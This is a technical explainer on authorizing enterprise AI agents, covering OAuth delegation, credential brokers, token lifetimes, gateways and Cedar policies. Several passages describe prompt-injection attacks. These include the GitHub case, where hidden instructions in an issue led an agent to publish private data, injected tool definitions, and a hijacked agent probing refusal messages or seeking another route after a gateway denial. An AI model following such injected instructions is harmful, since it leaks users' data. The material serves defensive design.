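Asking each employee to approve each server is also awkward for a large company. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced on 18 June a stable extension that moves the decision to the company's identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. After Dana signs in, the client asks the provider for a short-lived signed token called an ID-JAG. The protocol's *Identity assertion* documentation describes this token as a statement that a particular user may reach a particular MCP server through a particular client. The client then presents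 the ID-JAG to that server's authorization server and receives an access token. The underlying draft, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), uses token exchange to obtain the ID-JAG.

Administrators can then grant and withdraw access in one place. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, argues that individual consent is the wrong model for company applications. But the identity provider approves a connection between Dana, a client and a server without receiving any information about the pay report she wants, so the task grant still has to come from somewhere else.

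### Extending OAuth or replacing it

Critics of OAuth disagree about what should replace it for delegation. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, while agents come up with actions nobody listed in advance. They propose recording delegations in a central graph of users, agents and resources, and consulting it on every request. An employee could, for example, let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent runs inside the corporate network. The graph makes access easier to withdraw, but every check depends on it. Prakash instead proposes tokens that agents can narrow and services can verify without contacting a central server.

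Prakash also objects that OAuth needs an authorization server in every trust domain and that token exchange leaves no record of the delegation chain. The second objection is too strong, because nested `act` claims record the chain when the server includes them. The ID-JAG reduces the first problem for services that trust the same identity provider, but not for a chain of companies with no common provider.

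By contrast, McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that OAuth already has most of the necessary parts but lacks a consistent way to use them. His draft would standardize how different kinds of tokens represent an agent acting for a user. Even Prakash regards AIP as a complement to MCP's use of OAuth, which he considers simpler and more mature for a single client-server connection.

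For the pay report, token exchange is enough as long as the authorization server narrows the permissions at each hop. The case for letting the token holder narrow them is stronger when agents from several companies work together without a shared identity provider. Surapani and colleagues think the harder problem, which lies outside the token format, is turning a plain-language request into limits that software can enforce. Dana asked how the company's pay compares with the market. None of these protocols can determine from that question which files the agent should open or who should receive the report.

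## Short-lived and task-limited privileges

A company can limit how long a credential lasts, what it permits and who can use it, but tightening one of these limits does not tighten the others. The token that lets `hr-assistant` read salaries for Dana expires after five minutes and permits only reading, but anyone who copies it can use it. Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials when they configure it, covering every tool the role might need. An agent compiling a pay report therefore also holds credentials for everything else the HR department does.

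### A credential broker

A credential broker keeps the long-lived secrets and gives agents brief access once they prove who they are. Vault, HashiCorp's product for storing secrets, has accepted SPIFFE identities directly since version 1.21, according to Otsuka and colleagues. For the pay report, a request to a broker might go like this:

1. The harness connects with the agent's certificate. It sends proof of Dana's delegation, a task number and the access it wants, such as reading `hr/salaries.xlsx`.
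2. The broker verifies the certificate, finds the agent in the registry and checks that the task is still open.
3. It compares the request with what Dana, the agent and the task grant all permit.
4. It either issues a token that expires in minutes, or makes the call itself and returns only the result.
5. It logs the request and the decision, with the names of Dana and the agent.

If the broker issues a token, anything that exposes the harness's memory or logs also exposes the token. The broker can avoid this by making the call itself, or a gateway can insert the credential into calls that pass through it, so that the agent never holds the credential. But when the broker makes the calls, every call depends on it, and an attacker who breaks into it gets every agent's secrets.

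*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) combines the two options. At each delegation, its broker issues a narrower, short-lived token and ties it to the receiving agent's workload identity. The broker still checks every tool call itself. The design assumes an attacker may control the model completely.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a similar component, a credential wallet that runs as a separate process, and recommends that the wallet use the same wording for every refusal. If the wallet returned "no such file" for one request and "not permitted" for another, a hijacked agent could find out which files exist by guessing.

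Some secrets never pass through a broker. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) includes one-time passwords in email among the credentials agents handle. An agent with access to Dana's inbox could read the code that resets her payroll password, even if the broker protects all her other credentials.

### What a short lifetime achieves

The large cloud providers issue temporary credentials that last about an hour by default. When a program assumes a role on Amazon Web Services, the documented default is one hour and the minimum is 15 minutes. Google Cloud's access tokens for service accounts also last an hour by default. Microsoft Entra ID assigns a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes, which administrators can reduce to 10 minutes. A company that wants five-minute tokens will therefore probably need its own broker or authorization server.

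A shorter token lifetime reduces the number of calls a thief can make with a stolen token. If a token lasts L seconds and a thief copies it at a random moment between issue and expiry, it will remain valid for another L/2 seconds on average. A thief who makes r calls a second can therefore make an average of rL/2 calls.

| Lifetime | Average time left | Calls at one per second | Tokens per agent per day |
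|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 43,200 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1,800 | 24 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 450 | 96 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 150 | 288 |

These figures assume that nobody revokes the token, that the thief can't renew it, and that the thief starts using it immediately. The second assumption fails if the thief has lasting access to the harness, because he can copy the next token. If he copies each token as soon as it arrives, he gets the full lifetime L instead of half.

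The number of calls an attacker makes with a stolen token is only a rough guide to harm, since one call is enough to read a salary spreadsheet. Short token lifetimes protect more against an attacker who copies a large database record by record. They also help when tokens turn up in old logs or backups, because the tokens have usually expired by the time anyone finds them.

### Tying a token to its holder

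An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which means that possession is all a caller needs. A sender-constrained token also contains the fingerprint of a public key, and the service accepts it only from a caller that proves it holds the matching private key. OAuth has two standard ways to do this. One uses the certificate from a mutual TLS connection. The other, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), has the harness sign a small proof for every request:

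```
Token:  subject dana@example.com, scope files:read,
        fingerprint of key K
Proof:  GET https://files.example.com/hr/salaries.xlsx
        issued 14:03:10, unique number, hash of the token,
        signed with K
```

The file store verifies the proof and checks that its key matches the fingerprint in the token. Someone who finds the token in a log can't produce a proof without K.

The protection depends on K being harder to steal than the token, which it isn't if the harness keeps both in the same file. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) therefore proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware they can't be exported from, as phones and laptops do with passkeys. An intruder on the machine could still use the hardware to sign, but only until the company removed the intruder.

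### Raising and withdrawing access

With just-in-time elevation, an agent works with few privileges and receives more for a particular step. For example, before the pay report goes to Kim, an outside consultant, the broker could ask Dana to approve the email and then grant access for that one message. The agent must not be able to use her approval for anything else. Zhou and Zhang describe a protocol called SUDP that ties the user's approval to a standardized description of the operation. A custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description, so the agent can't use approval for an email to Kim to send one to anyone else.

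A token can outlast its task as well as Dana's session, and Surapani and colleagues note that OAuth scopes can't express "until the task is complete". The *task based authorization* guide from OpenFGA, an open-source authorization project, suggests making the task itself a principal. The application then checks that both Dana and the task have permission to open the file. Once the report is finished, the task's permissions can be deleted, and the next check will deny access to the file.

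Revocation is often slower than administrators expect. The file store can verify a signed token without contacting the server that issued it, so it can keep accepting the token after the server has revoked it. The file store could check with the server on every request, which adds a delay to each one, or it could subscribe to revocation notices. Continuous Access Evaluation, Microsoft's version of the subscription approach, can take up to 15 minutes, according to Microsoft's documentation. A broker that checks every call can refuse the next call after a revocation.

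Revocation matters most for long-lived tokens. If the company cuts off a stolen token at a time R after the theft, and R is shorter than L, the average exposure falls from L/2 to

R − R²/2L

For a 24-hour token and a response within one hour, this comes to 58.75 minutes, or 3,525 calls instead of 43,200. The same response makes no difference for a 15-minute token, which will already have expired.

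When agents delegate to other agents, revoking the first token must also revoke every token derived from it. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* passes the revocation down the chain. Shared sub-agents complicate this, because `summarizer` may be working for other employees when Dana's delegation ends. Zhou and Zhang cite a system called VERA that removes individual links in the delegation graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another valid path leads to that agent.

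### A stolen token and a misled agent

In August 2025, attackers stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift, a website chat assistant sold by Salesloft, to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export customer records, which they searched for passwords and cloud keys. More than 700 organizations may have been affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

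Shorter-lived access tokens would have done little on their own, because the attackers reportedly also had refresh tokens, which they could use to obtain new access tokens until the tokens were revoked. Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage. The exported data included support cases, where customers sometimes paste passwords and keys, and a chat assistant may not need to read every case.

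The evidence for limiting who can use a token is better. Okta, the identity company, reported that the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Sender-constrained tokens might also have protected Drift's other customers. But the attackers got the tokens by breaking into Drift's cloud environment, and they could also have taken any signing keys stored there.

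In the second case, which involved no theft, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in May 2025 on an agent connected to GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The agent's token covered all of a user's projects, public and private. The researchers posted an issue on a public project with hidden instructions in it. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it followed the instructions, read the private projects and published details from them on the public one, including the user's salary.

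A five-minute token would have been valid for the whole attack, and a sender-constrained token would only have confirmed that the real agent was calling. A short-lived token doesn't restrain a hijacked agent that holds it legitimately, and a harness that renews tokens automatically will keep giving the agent new ones. A token limited to the public project would have stopped this attack, because the agent couldn't have read anything private.

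### Working out what a task needs

Somebody has to decide which permissions are narrow enough for each task, and administrators can't do that by hand for every request. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate them from the agent's plan. The agent submits a list of the tool calls it intends to make, and MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes permit each call in the services' public documentation. It then solves a small optimization problem:

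```
minimize    the sum of cost(s) · x(s) over all scopes s
subject to  every planned call has at least one chosen scope
            that permits it
```

Here x(s) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope s and 0 otherwise, and cost(s) is the number of operations that s permits. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best combination, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for instance, 24 of 37 operations can be authorized in several ways.

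The user sees the chosen scopes and can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope then gives the agent a session token, checks each call against the approved scopes, and attaches the user's real credential to calls that pass. If a malicious email causes the agent to add a deletion to a read-only plan, MiniScope has to request a broader scope, and the user has a chance to notice.

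Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. They compared the scopes it chose with those chosen by language models given the same plan and list of scopes. Proprietary models from 2025 matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and open models matched it 20–34% of the time. Because MiniScope's own answers were the standard, this comparison could not show a model outperforming it. The timings are more informative. For tasks across several applications, MiniScope increased the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, while choosing scopes with GPT-5 increased it to 20.50 seconds.

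The study also found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting email, although the connector only offered tools for reading it.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted the user for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. People who see that many prompts may well stop reading them.

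A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, using tasks generated from those tables. For 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, at least two grants were each sufficient, neither contained the other, and no smaller grant would have been enough. The figure for Google was 3.2%. For example, to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can use a scope that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only scope that covers 565. MiniScope's cost formula selects the first because it counts operations. A company worried about damage to its data would probably prefer the read-only scope. Xu proposes showing such alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

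### Matching requests to the task's wording

MiniScope works from the agent's plan, which may already be wrong or compromised. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the user's request instead. A trusted proxy captures the request before the agent receives it and sends a copy to the authorization server. When the agent asks for tools, a language model on the server judges whether the task calls for each one, and the server issues a token only for the tools that pass this check.

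To test this, they had GPT-4o write tasks for tools on 12 MCP servers, three tasks for each set of tools. They then paired the tasks with both correct and incorrect tool requests. Most of the incorrect requests were for another tool on the same server, which made them harder to reject. GPT-4o also acted as the judge:

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved |
|---|---|---|
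| 1 | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% |

A simpler method, which compared tool descriptions by similarity of meaning, approved only 55% of the needed tools even for single-tool tasks.

Errors add up when a task needs several tools. If the judge approves each needed tool 57% of the time, independently, it approves all three tools in 0.57³, or 19%, of three-tool tasks. El Helou and colleagues report a combined false negative rate of 78% for these tasks, close to the 81% this implies. The judge did better on a public dataset whose tasks stated the required steps more explicitly, approving 86% of the tools needed for three-tool tasks. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes.

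Even a perfect judge wouldn't prevent the salary leak, because it evaluates only each tool's name and description, not the message's recipient or content.

### Authorizing one exact operation

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that scopes are the wrong unit, because they permit a kind of operation, such as a transfer, and the user wants a particular one, such as $100 to Bob. Their system, PAUTH, checks the arguments of every call against the task. Suppose Dana asks the agent to email the average salary in the spreadsheet to Kim. PAUTH would handle the request as follows:

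1. Dana signs the text of the task, and a proxy sends it to the file store and the mail server with a description of the available tools.
2. A language model on each server translates the task into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the part that determines the call this server should expect, called a slice. The mail server's slice might be:

```
let pay = files.read_column("hr/salaries.xlsx", "salary")
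mail.send("kim@consultant.example", sum(pay) / len(pay))
```

3. The agent reads the salaries. The file store returns them in a signed envelope that records which call produced them.
4. The agent sends the average to the mail server and attaches the envelope. The mail server verifies the signature, recalculates the average, and compares the result and the recipient with the agent's call.

If hidden text on a web page had made the agent change the address or add rows from the spreadsheet, the call wouldn't match and the server would ask Dana about it. The agent can't forge the envelope because it doesn't have the file store's key.

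The test used 634 adversarial calls and 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. The adversarial calls changed an amount or recipient, used a tool outside the task, or skipped a condition such as a spending limit. With the original wording, PAUTH authorized 71 of the 100 tasks without asking the user. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to a file for it, and after the researchers rewrote them, all 100 passed. PAUTH authorized none of the adversarial calls and instead asked the user about each one. Those calls differed from the expected ones in exactly the respects that PAUTH compares, so this result mainly shows that the software works as designed. Translating a task cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents, and each server pays for its own translation.

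PAUTH suits payments better than salary reports. To recalculate the average, the mail server needs the individual salaries in the envelope. If an outside company runs that server, the check discloses the salaries to that company unless the file store offers the average as a separate operation. Dana's original request is even harder to check because she wanted a written comparison with the market. PAUTH treats model-written text as a value that nothing can match, so the mail server would prompt Dana to approve the email, and she would have to check it for individual salaries herself.

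### Resources acquired along the way

An agent can also gain access that wasn't in its original grant. Suppose `hr-assistant` is allowed to start a cloud machine to process a large set of benchmarks, and the machine comes with its own service account. The agent's token expires after five minutes, but the machine and its account remain. If that account has administrator rights, the agent now has far more power than Dana delegated.

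Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that every earlier check can pass even when an agent acquires a resource that exceeds its task's limits. The agent may have permission to start a machine, the price may be within budget, and the provider may deliver what the agent ordered. They propose a separate decision before the agent can use anything it acquires. A broker holds the new resource in quarantine, queries the provider about what the resource can actually do, and activates it only if the result fits the task's limits. The agent receives a handle instead of the real credential, and the broker checks each later use.

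The limits apply to the total of everything the agent has acquired. An agent allowed one worker can't enroll four free ones under different names. A refund doesn't entitle the agent to a replacement either, because the refund returns the money without destroying the credential.

In tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test of 18 cases using Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized start. Zhu and Wang specified the cases themselves, and their guarantees assume that every acquisition goes through the broker. If the agent can open a browser and sign up for a free service, the broker will have no record of the account.

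## The gateway: what happens to one tool call

At 14:05, `hr-assistant` has finished the pay report, and the model requests a call to `send_email` with Kim's address and the text of the report. The harness doesn't contact the mail server itself. The company has given it a single address for all its tools, and that address belongs to a gateway, which handles the call in nine steps:

| Step | Input | Output |
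|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool list | The harness's request for tools, sent before the task starts | Definitions of the tools this agent may use |
| 2. Interception | The model's call to `send_email` | The tool's name and arguments, with the call on hold |
| 3. Token validation | The access token sent with the call | Verified names for Dana and the agent, or an error |
| 4. Context | Those names and the arguments | One set of facts: user, agent, task, recipient, time |
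| 5. Policy decision | The facts and the current rules | Allow, deny, or one of the outcomes below |
| 6. Credential insertion | The permitted call | The same call with a credential for the mail server |
| 7. Forwarding | The completed call | The mail server's response |
| 8. Response inspection | That response | The version the model will read |
| 9. Logging | The facts, decision and result | An audit record |

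The gateway is the enforcement point because it stops or forwards the call. The decision point, which evaluates the rules in step 5, may be a separate service.

### The tool list

The open-source proxy agentgateway removes forbidden tools from the tool list before the client receives it, according to its *MCP authorization* documentation. AWS's AgentCore service does the same. The list sent to `hr-assistant` would include `send_email` but not a tool for editing salaries.

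Hiding a tool works much better than telling the model not to use it. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, gave three models 200 tasks in which a forbidden tool was the best match for the request. Even when the prompt listed the permitted tools, the models chose a forbidden one in 4.0%, 11.5% and 37.0% of tasks. The test forced them to pick a tool, which probably raised those figures, and all three were small models. When forbidden tools were removed from the list the models saw, the rate was zero by construction. Uppala's proxy also checks each call when it arrives, because injected text can give the model the name of a tool that was never on the list.

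A tool's description can contain hidden instructions. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit checks for these instructions and for tool names that imitate trusted ones before the model receives the tool list.

How the gateway presents the tool list also affects how often attacks succeed. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2026) compared four gateways that show the agent every tool with three that offer a few search functions for finding tools. With GPT-5.4, attacks using malicious text in tool definitions succeeded 45–54% of the time through the full-list gateways and about 31% of the time through the search-based ones. Agents completed similar shares of ordinary tasks, 87.2% with the full-list gateways and 85.1% with the search-based ones. Bifrost, a search-based gateway, had an attack success rate of roughly 20%, partly because it shortens tool descriptions. Each figure comes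 from a single run with default settings.

### From the token to the decision

In step 3, the gateway checks the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry time. The audience has to be the gateway, so it would reject a token issued for the mail server. If the token records the delegation, the gateway now has the names of both Dana and the agent.

The gateway then collects the facts that the rules need, and products differ in which facts they make available. In agentgateway, rules attached to individual tools can use the tool's name and the user's identity but not the call's arguments, such as an email's recipient. A company can use these rules to control whether `hr-assistant` may send email. To control whether it may send email to Kim, the company has to attach a rule to the route, which is the path that requests take through the gateway.

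According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, when an agent makes an outgoing call, the gateway first verifies that a policy lets the agent reach the destination. It then looks the destination up in a registry, and then runs any content filters the company has configured. If no access policy matches, the gateway refuses the call. It can base rules on a call's contents only when the call uses MCP.

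### Inserting the credential

So far the call has carried no credential that the mail server would accept. Once the call is allowed, the gateway adds one. It can exchange Dana's token for a short-lived token whose audience is the mail server, or use a stored secret. `hr-assistant` never holds that token or the secret, and neither is added to a refused call.

Okta built its gateway around this step. The gateway holds the credentials for services such as GitHub and Slack, and gives the agent only a short-lived token for the gateway itself. Ping Identity's *Agent Gateway* rewrites tokens and headers so each service receives only what it needs.

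### Inspecting the response

The mail server returns little more than a message number. The response to the earlier call that fetched the benchmark page is far more dangerous because it contains the hidden instruction. Microsoft's toolkit checks responses against content rules before the agent receives them, and Google offers a filter, Model Armor, that scans them for injected instructions.

Without such a filter, the gateway does little against this kind of attack. Zheng and colleagues also planted malicious text in the data that tools returned. With GPT-5.4, success rates for the two gateway designs differed by at most about three percentage points. The tests used default settings, so they can't be used to estimate how much an optional filter would help.

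### Outcomes, and what follows a refusal

The decision can go five ways:

- **Allow:** Kim gets the report as written.
- **Deny:** nothing leaves, and the gateway returns an error.
- **Alter:** the gateway changes an argument, for example by removing a copied address.
- **Redact:** the gateway replaces sensitive text, such as the names beside the salaries.
- **Hold:** the call waits until a person approves or rejects it.

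Altering and redacting let the task continue, but they can mislead the agent. If the gateway strips a table from the email and reports success, the agent will tell Dana that Kim has the full report. The response should state what the gateway changed.

After a refusal, the harness adds the error to the model's input like any other tool result. In a test of AWS's gateway, the error included "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement". The model may then explain the problem to Dana, try the same call again, or look for another way to get the report to Kim, such as a shared link. An agent that keeps retrying can overload the gateway, so some designs limit the rate of calls. *Governed MCP* (2026) gives example limits of ten web requests and one shell command a second.

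Models also differ in what they do when the tool they need is missing. Uppala gave each model 100 requests that its permitted tools couldn't satisfy and let it decline. With the filtered list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of cases and Qwen 2.5 7B in 86%. Llama 3.1 8B made no call in only 29%, and usually called an unsuitable tool instead. Those calls stayed within the agent's permissions, but a permitted tool can still do damage if used for the wrong purpose.

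### A measured example

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an interception system in enough detail to follow a call through it. AEGIS patches the software libraries that agents use to contact language models. When a model's output contains a tool call, the patched library pauses the agent and sends the call to the AEGIS server, which does three things:

1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, through up to 32 levels of nesting and up to 10,000 items. If a call exceeds either limit, AEGIS treats it as suspicious, so an attacker can't hide a command by burying it deeper.
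2. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, including database attacks, sensitive file paths and personal data. The contents count for more than the tool's name, so giving a dangerous tool a harmless name doesn't help.
3. It checks the call against the company's own policies.

AEGIS blocks tool calls that violate a policy, holds those it rates as high risk, and allows the rest. It stopped all 48 attacks in the test. Yuan and colleagues chose those attacks from documented techniques, which AEGIS's patterns are also meant to detect, so the result is little evidence of how well it would stop new techniques.

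It also wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries containing an OR condition, which resembles a common attack. If every call were equally likely to be wrongly stopped, a task with 20 calls would have a 21% chance of at least one false stop (1 − 0.988²⁰). In practice, these errors would mostly affect agents that query databases.

One of the paper's examples is close to the pay report. An agent calls `send_email` with a customer's social security number and card number in the text, and AEGIS holds the call after 5.9 milliseconds. But the pay report's table of names and pay could pass, because the personal data types that the paper names include card numbers and access keys but not salaries. AEGIS might also hold a harmless email, because it counted an email address among the personal data in that example, and the only address in the call was the recipient's.

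### Waiting for a person

When AEGIS holds a call, the agent stops all other work and checks the server for a decision every two seconds, for up to five minutes. A reviewer sees the tool, the full arguments and the reasons for the hold, and then allows or blocks the call.

The tokens in the pay-report example also last five minutes, so Dana's delegation could expire while the email waits for approval. The gateway should therefore repeat steps 3 to 5 after approval. It should also send exactly the message the reviewer saw.

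Choosing the reviewer involves a trade-off. Dana knows who Kim is and whether Kim needs individual salaries, while someone on the security team probably doesn't. But if Dana is the one leaking the data, asking her to approve the message won't stop the leak. A company could let the user approve routine messages and require a second person's approval when the data is sensitive.

The number of requests is a problem either way. Suppose 2,000 employees have agents that each make 50 calls a day, and the gateway holds 1% of them for approval. At 30 seconds each, reviewing those 1,000 calls would take more than eight hours a day, and reading a pay report properly takes longer than 30 seconds. People who approve almost everything may stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Yuan and colleagues measured attacks, delays and false alarms, but not how many bad calls reviewers catch.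 The safest way to keep reviewers reading is to require approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as sending data outside the company.

### How much time a gateway adds

Published timings measure different things. For example, *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) timed only the access check, while Zheng and colleagues timed whole tool calls.

| Source | Typical time | What it covers |
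|---|---|---|
| *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* | 0.03–0.10 ms | Added time for an access check on an isolated server |
| Uppala | 1.5 ms | Processing a request for the tool list on one machine |
| Yuan and colleagues | 8.3 ms | Extraction, network round trip, scan and policy check, run locally |
| Zheng and colleagues | About 600 ms | A whole tool call through a full-list gateway |

For AEGIS, 95% of checks took less than 14.7 milliseconds and 99% less than 23.1, though a chart in the same paper gives 16.1 and 20.8. Microsoft claims, based on its own tests, that its toolkit evaluates policies in less than a millisecond. A language model often takes seconds to produce its next step, so the delay from any of these checks would not be noticeable, at least on a lightly loaded local network.

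Long tool lists use far more tokens and time. When Zheng and colleagues added 1,500 irrelevant tools, the full-list gateways' input to GPT-5.4 grew from 8,300 to 233,300 tokens per turn, or about 150 for each added tool. Their average task time rose from 20.8 to 64.1 seconds. The search-based gateways were slower with no extra tools, at 30.1 seconds, but took only 38.7 seconds with all 1,500. Removing the tools that `hr-assistant` isn't allowed to use therefore saves time as well as reducing risk.

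### The audit record

Suppose Dana approves the email. An investigator should later be able to find a record like this:

```
{
  "time":          "2026-10-07T14:06:12Z",
  "request":       "req-88213",
  "task":          "pay-report-207",
  "user":          "dana@example.com",
  "agent":         "spiffe://example.com/agent/hr-assistant",
  "cert_serial":   "5C19A2",
  "tool":          "send_email",
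  "recipient":     "kim@consultant.example",
  "body_hash":     "sha256:9b1e...",
  "policy":        "outside-email, version 12",
  "decision":      "allow after approval",
  "approved_by":   "dana@example.com",
  "previous_hash": "sha256:41c7..."
}
```

The user and agent come from the token, and the certificate's serial number identifies the running copy. The record includes the policy version because the company may rewrite the rule next month, and the investigator needs to know which rule applied on 7 October. The record contains a hash of the email's text rather than the text itself, which keeps salaries out of the log. If the investigator finds a copy of the message, they can compare its hash with the recorded one to check whether it is the message the gateway sent.

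The last field protects the log by storing a hash of the previous record, so changing an old record breaks every link after it. AEGIS uses this method and also signs each record. But in the code that Yuan and colleagues print, the hash covers the agent, tool call and time, but not the decision, so someone could apparently change "block" to "allow" without breaking the chain. Their sample records also lack the user and the policy version. *Governed MCP* includes the decision in its chained records, along with the check that produced it. An attacker who controls the gateway and its signing keys could still rebuild even a complete chain, but regularly sending the latest hash to a separate system would expose that.

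Companies should also check what their gateway records. AWS offers a mode that evaluates rules without enforcing them, and its *API GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* page recommends using this mode before enforcement begins. In December 2025, a tester for the cloud consultancy Classmethod found that log entries in this mode looked the same whether policy would have allowed or denied the call (*Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*). AWS records the hypothetical decisions in traces, which are separate from the logs, so a company that keeps only the logs would lose them.

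### Comparing the products

The functions below come from the makers' own descriptions.

| Gateway | Main functions | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| agentgateway (open source) | Validates tokens, filters tool lists, applies rules to calls | Tool-level rules can't read arguments |
| Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit (open source) | Scans tool definitions, checks calls and responses, keeps hash-chained logs | In preview as of April 2026; judges each call separately |
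| AWS AgentCore Gateway | Checks identity and arguments, can consider earlier calls in the session | Covers only traffic sent through it |
| Google Agent Gateway | Checks agent identity and destination, filters content | Governs agents on two Google platforms; 5,000 registered resources per gateway |
| Okta Agent Gateway | Holds credentials, links each call to an agent and a person | Research release |
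| Ping Identity Agent Gateway | Validates tokens, limits request rates, rewrites tokens and headers | Sits in front of MCP servers |

The cloud services suit companies whose agents already run on those clouds. AWS fully released its policy feature on 3 March (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Once a company attaches a policy to the gateway, AWS blocks every call that no rule permits. The open-source proxies work with agents from many sources, but the company has to run the proxies itself.

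Okta's gateway is meant to work alongside an existing one, which continues to route traffic. Agentgateway's rules can refer to the user named in a token, so Okta's promotional claim that traditional gateways don't attribute calls to individual users is too broad. Okta plans to start basing decisions on an agent's intent in 2027, which its president of products called a hard problem in an interview (Anthony, 2026, *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*). Researchers have not yet settled how narrowly to limit an agent without blocking legitimate work.

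Good figures on how many companies use gateways are hard to find. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026), which promotes gateways, relies on growth figures that software companies gave investors in August. Datadog reported 22 times as many MCP tool calls as in the last quarter of 2025, and Atlassian reported a rise of 400% in one quarter. Both companies benefit from appearing popular with AI agents, and neither disclosed the number it started from. Their figures also measure MCP traffic, which may not pass through a gateway.

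### When the gateway fails

If every tool call goes through one gateway, an outage affects every agent. The company has to choose in advance what the gateway does when it can't get a policy decision. It can fail closed, which refuses the call and stops work, or fail open, which forwards the call unchecked. If it fails open, an attacker who can overload the decision point can bypass the policy.

In July 2026, the sample configuration in Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* set `failOpen: true` with a one-second timeout, so a call would go through if its authorization check took longer than a second. By September, Google Cloud had changed the sample to `failOpen: false`, which refuses the call instead. Cerbos, which makes a policy engine that works with agentgateway, also recommends refusing calls when the engine is unreachable.

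Failing closed is the right choice for Dana's email, because the company can't recall a sent email, whereas a late report does little harm. Exempting public web pages isn't safe, because a search for benchmarks can include salaries in the query.

Running several copies of the gateway makes the dilemma less common. The copies need to share each agent's session information, or a call that moves to another copy may lose its context. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a gateway that synchronizes this information so that all copies make consistent forwarding decisions. An outage can still occur after the mail server accepts the message but before the agent receives confirmation. The agent may then send the report twice, unless the mail server recognizes the repeated request number.

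A gateway that stores credentials carries the same risk as a credential broker, since an intruder could act as any agent in the company. The Drift theft followed this pattern. To reduce the damage, the company can have the gateway request a short-lived token for each call, so that it stores few lasting secrets, and can give sensitive departments such as HR their own gateways. An intruder who controls the gateway could still request new tokens, so the authorization server should set its own limits on the tokens it issues.

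## Writing policies and deciding whether a call is allowed

When the gateway has collected the facts about Dana's email, the decision point has to turn them into an answer. It does so with a policy, which is a function:

decision = f(principal, action, resource, context)

The principal is the agent, the action is the tool it tries to run, and the resource is the server or file that the tool acts on. Context holds everything else, such as the user's department, the time and the call's arguments. A function of these four inputs evaluates each call separately, so a rule that depends on earlier calls also needs a record of them.

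### A rule for the email tool

Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, expresses the function as a list of rules that each begin with `permit` or `forbid`. This one lets the pay-report agent send email inside the company on behalf of HR staff:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"hr-assistant",
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource == Server::"mail"
)
when {
  context.user.department == "HR" &&
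  context.input.to like "*@example.com"
};
```

The star stands for any sequence of characters. Suppose Dana, who works in HR, asks the agent to send the report to her colleague Lee:

```
principal:  hr-assistant
action:     send_email
resource:   mail
context:    user.department = "HR"
            input.to = "lee@example.com"
```

Every condition holds, so the decision is Allow, and the engine returns the rule's identifier for the audit record. If the recipient is `kim@consultant.example`, the last condition fails and no other rule permits the call, so the decision is Deny. According to Cedar's documentation, the list of determining rules is then empty, because no rule caused the refusal. To let Dana approve the email to Kim, the company would add a second `permit` that requires an approval in the context.

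Cedar combines the rules as follows:

allow = (at least one permit matches) and (no forbid matches)

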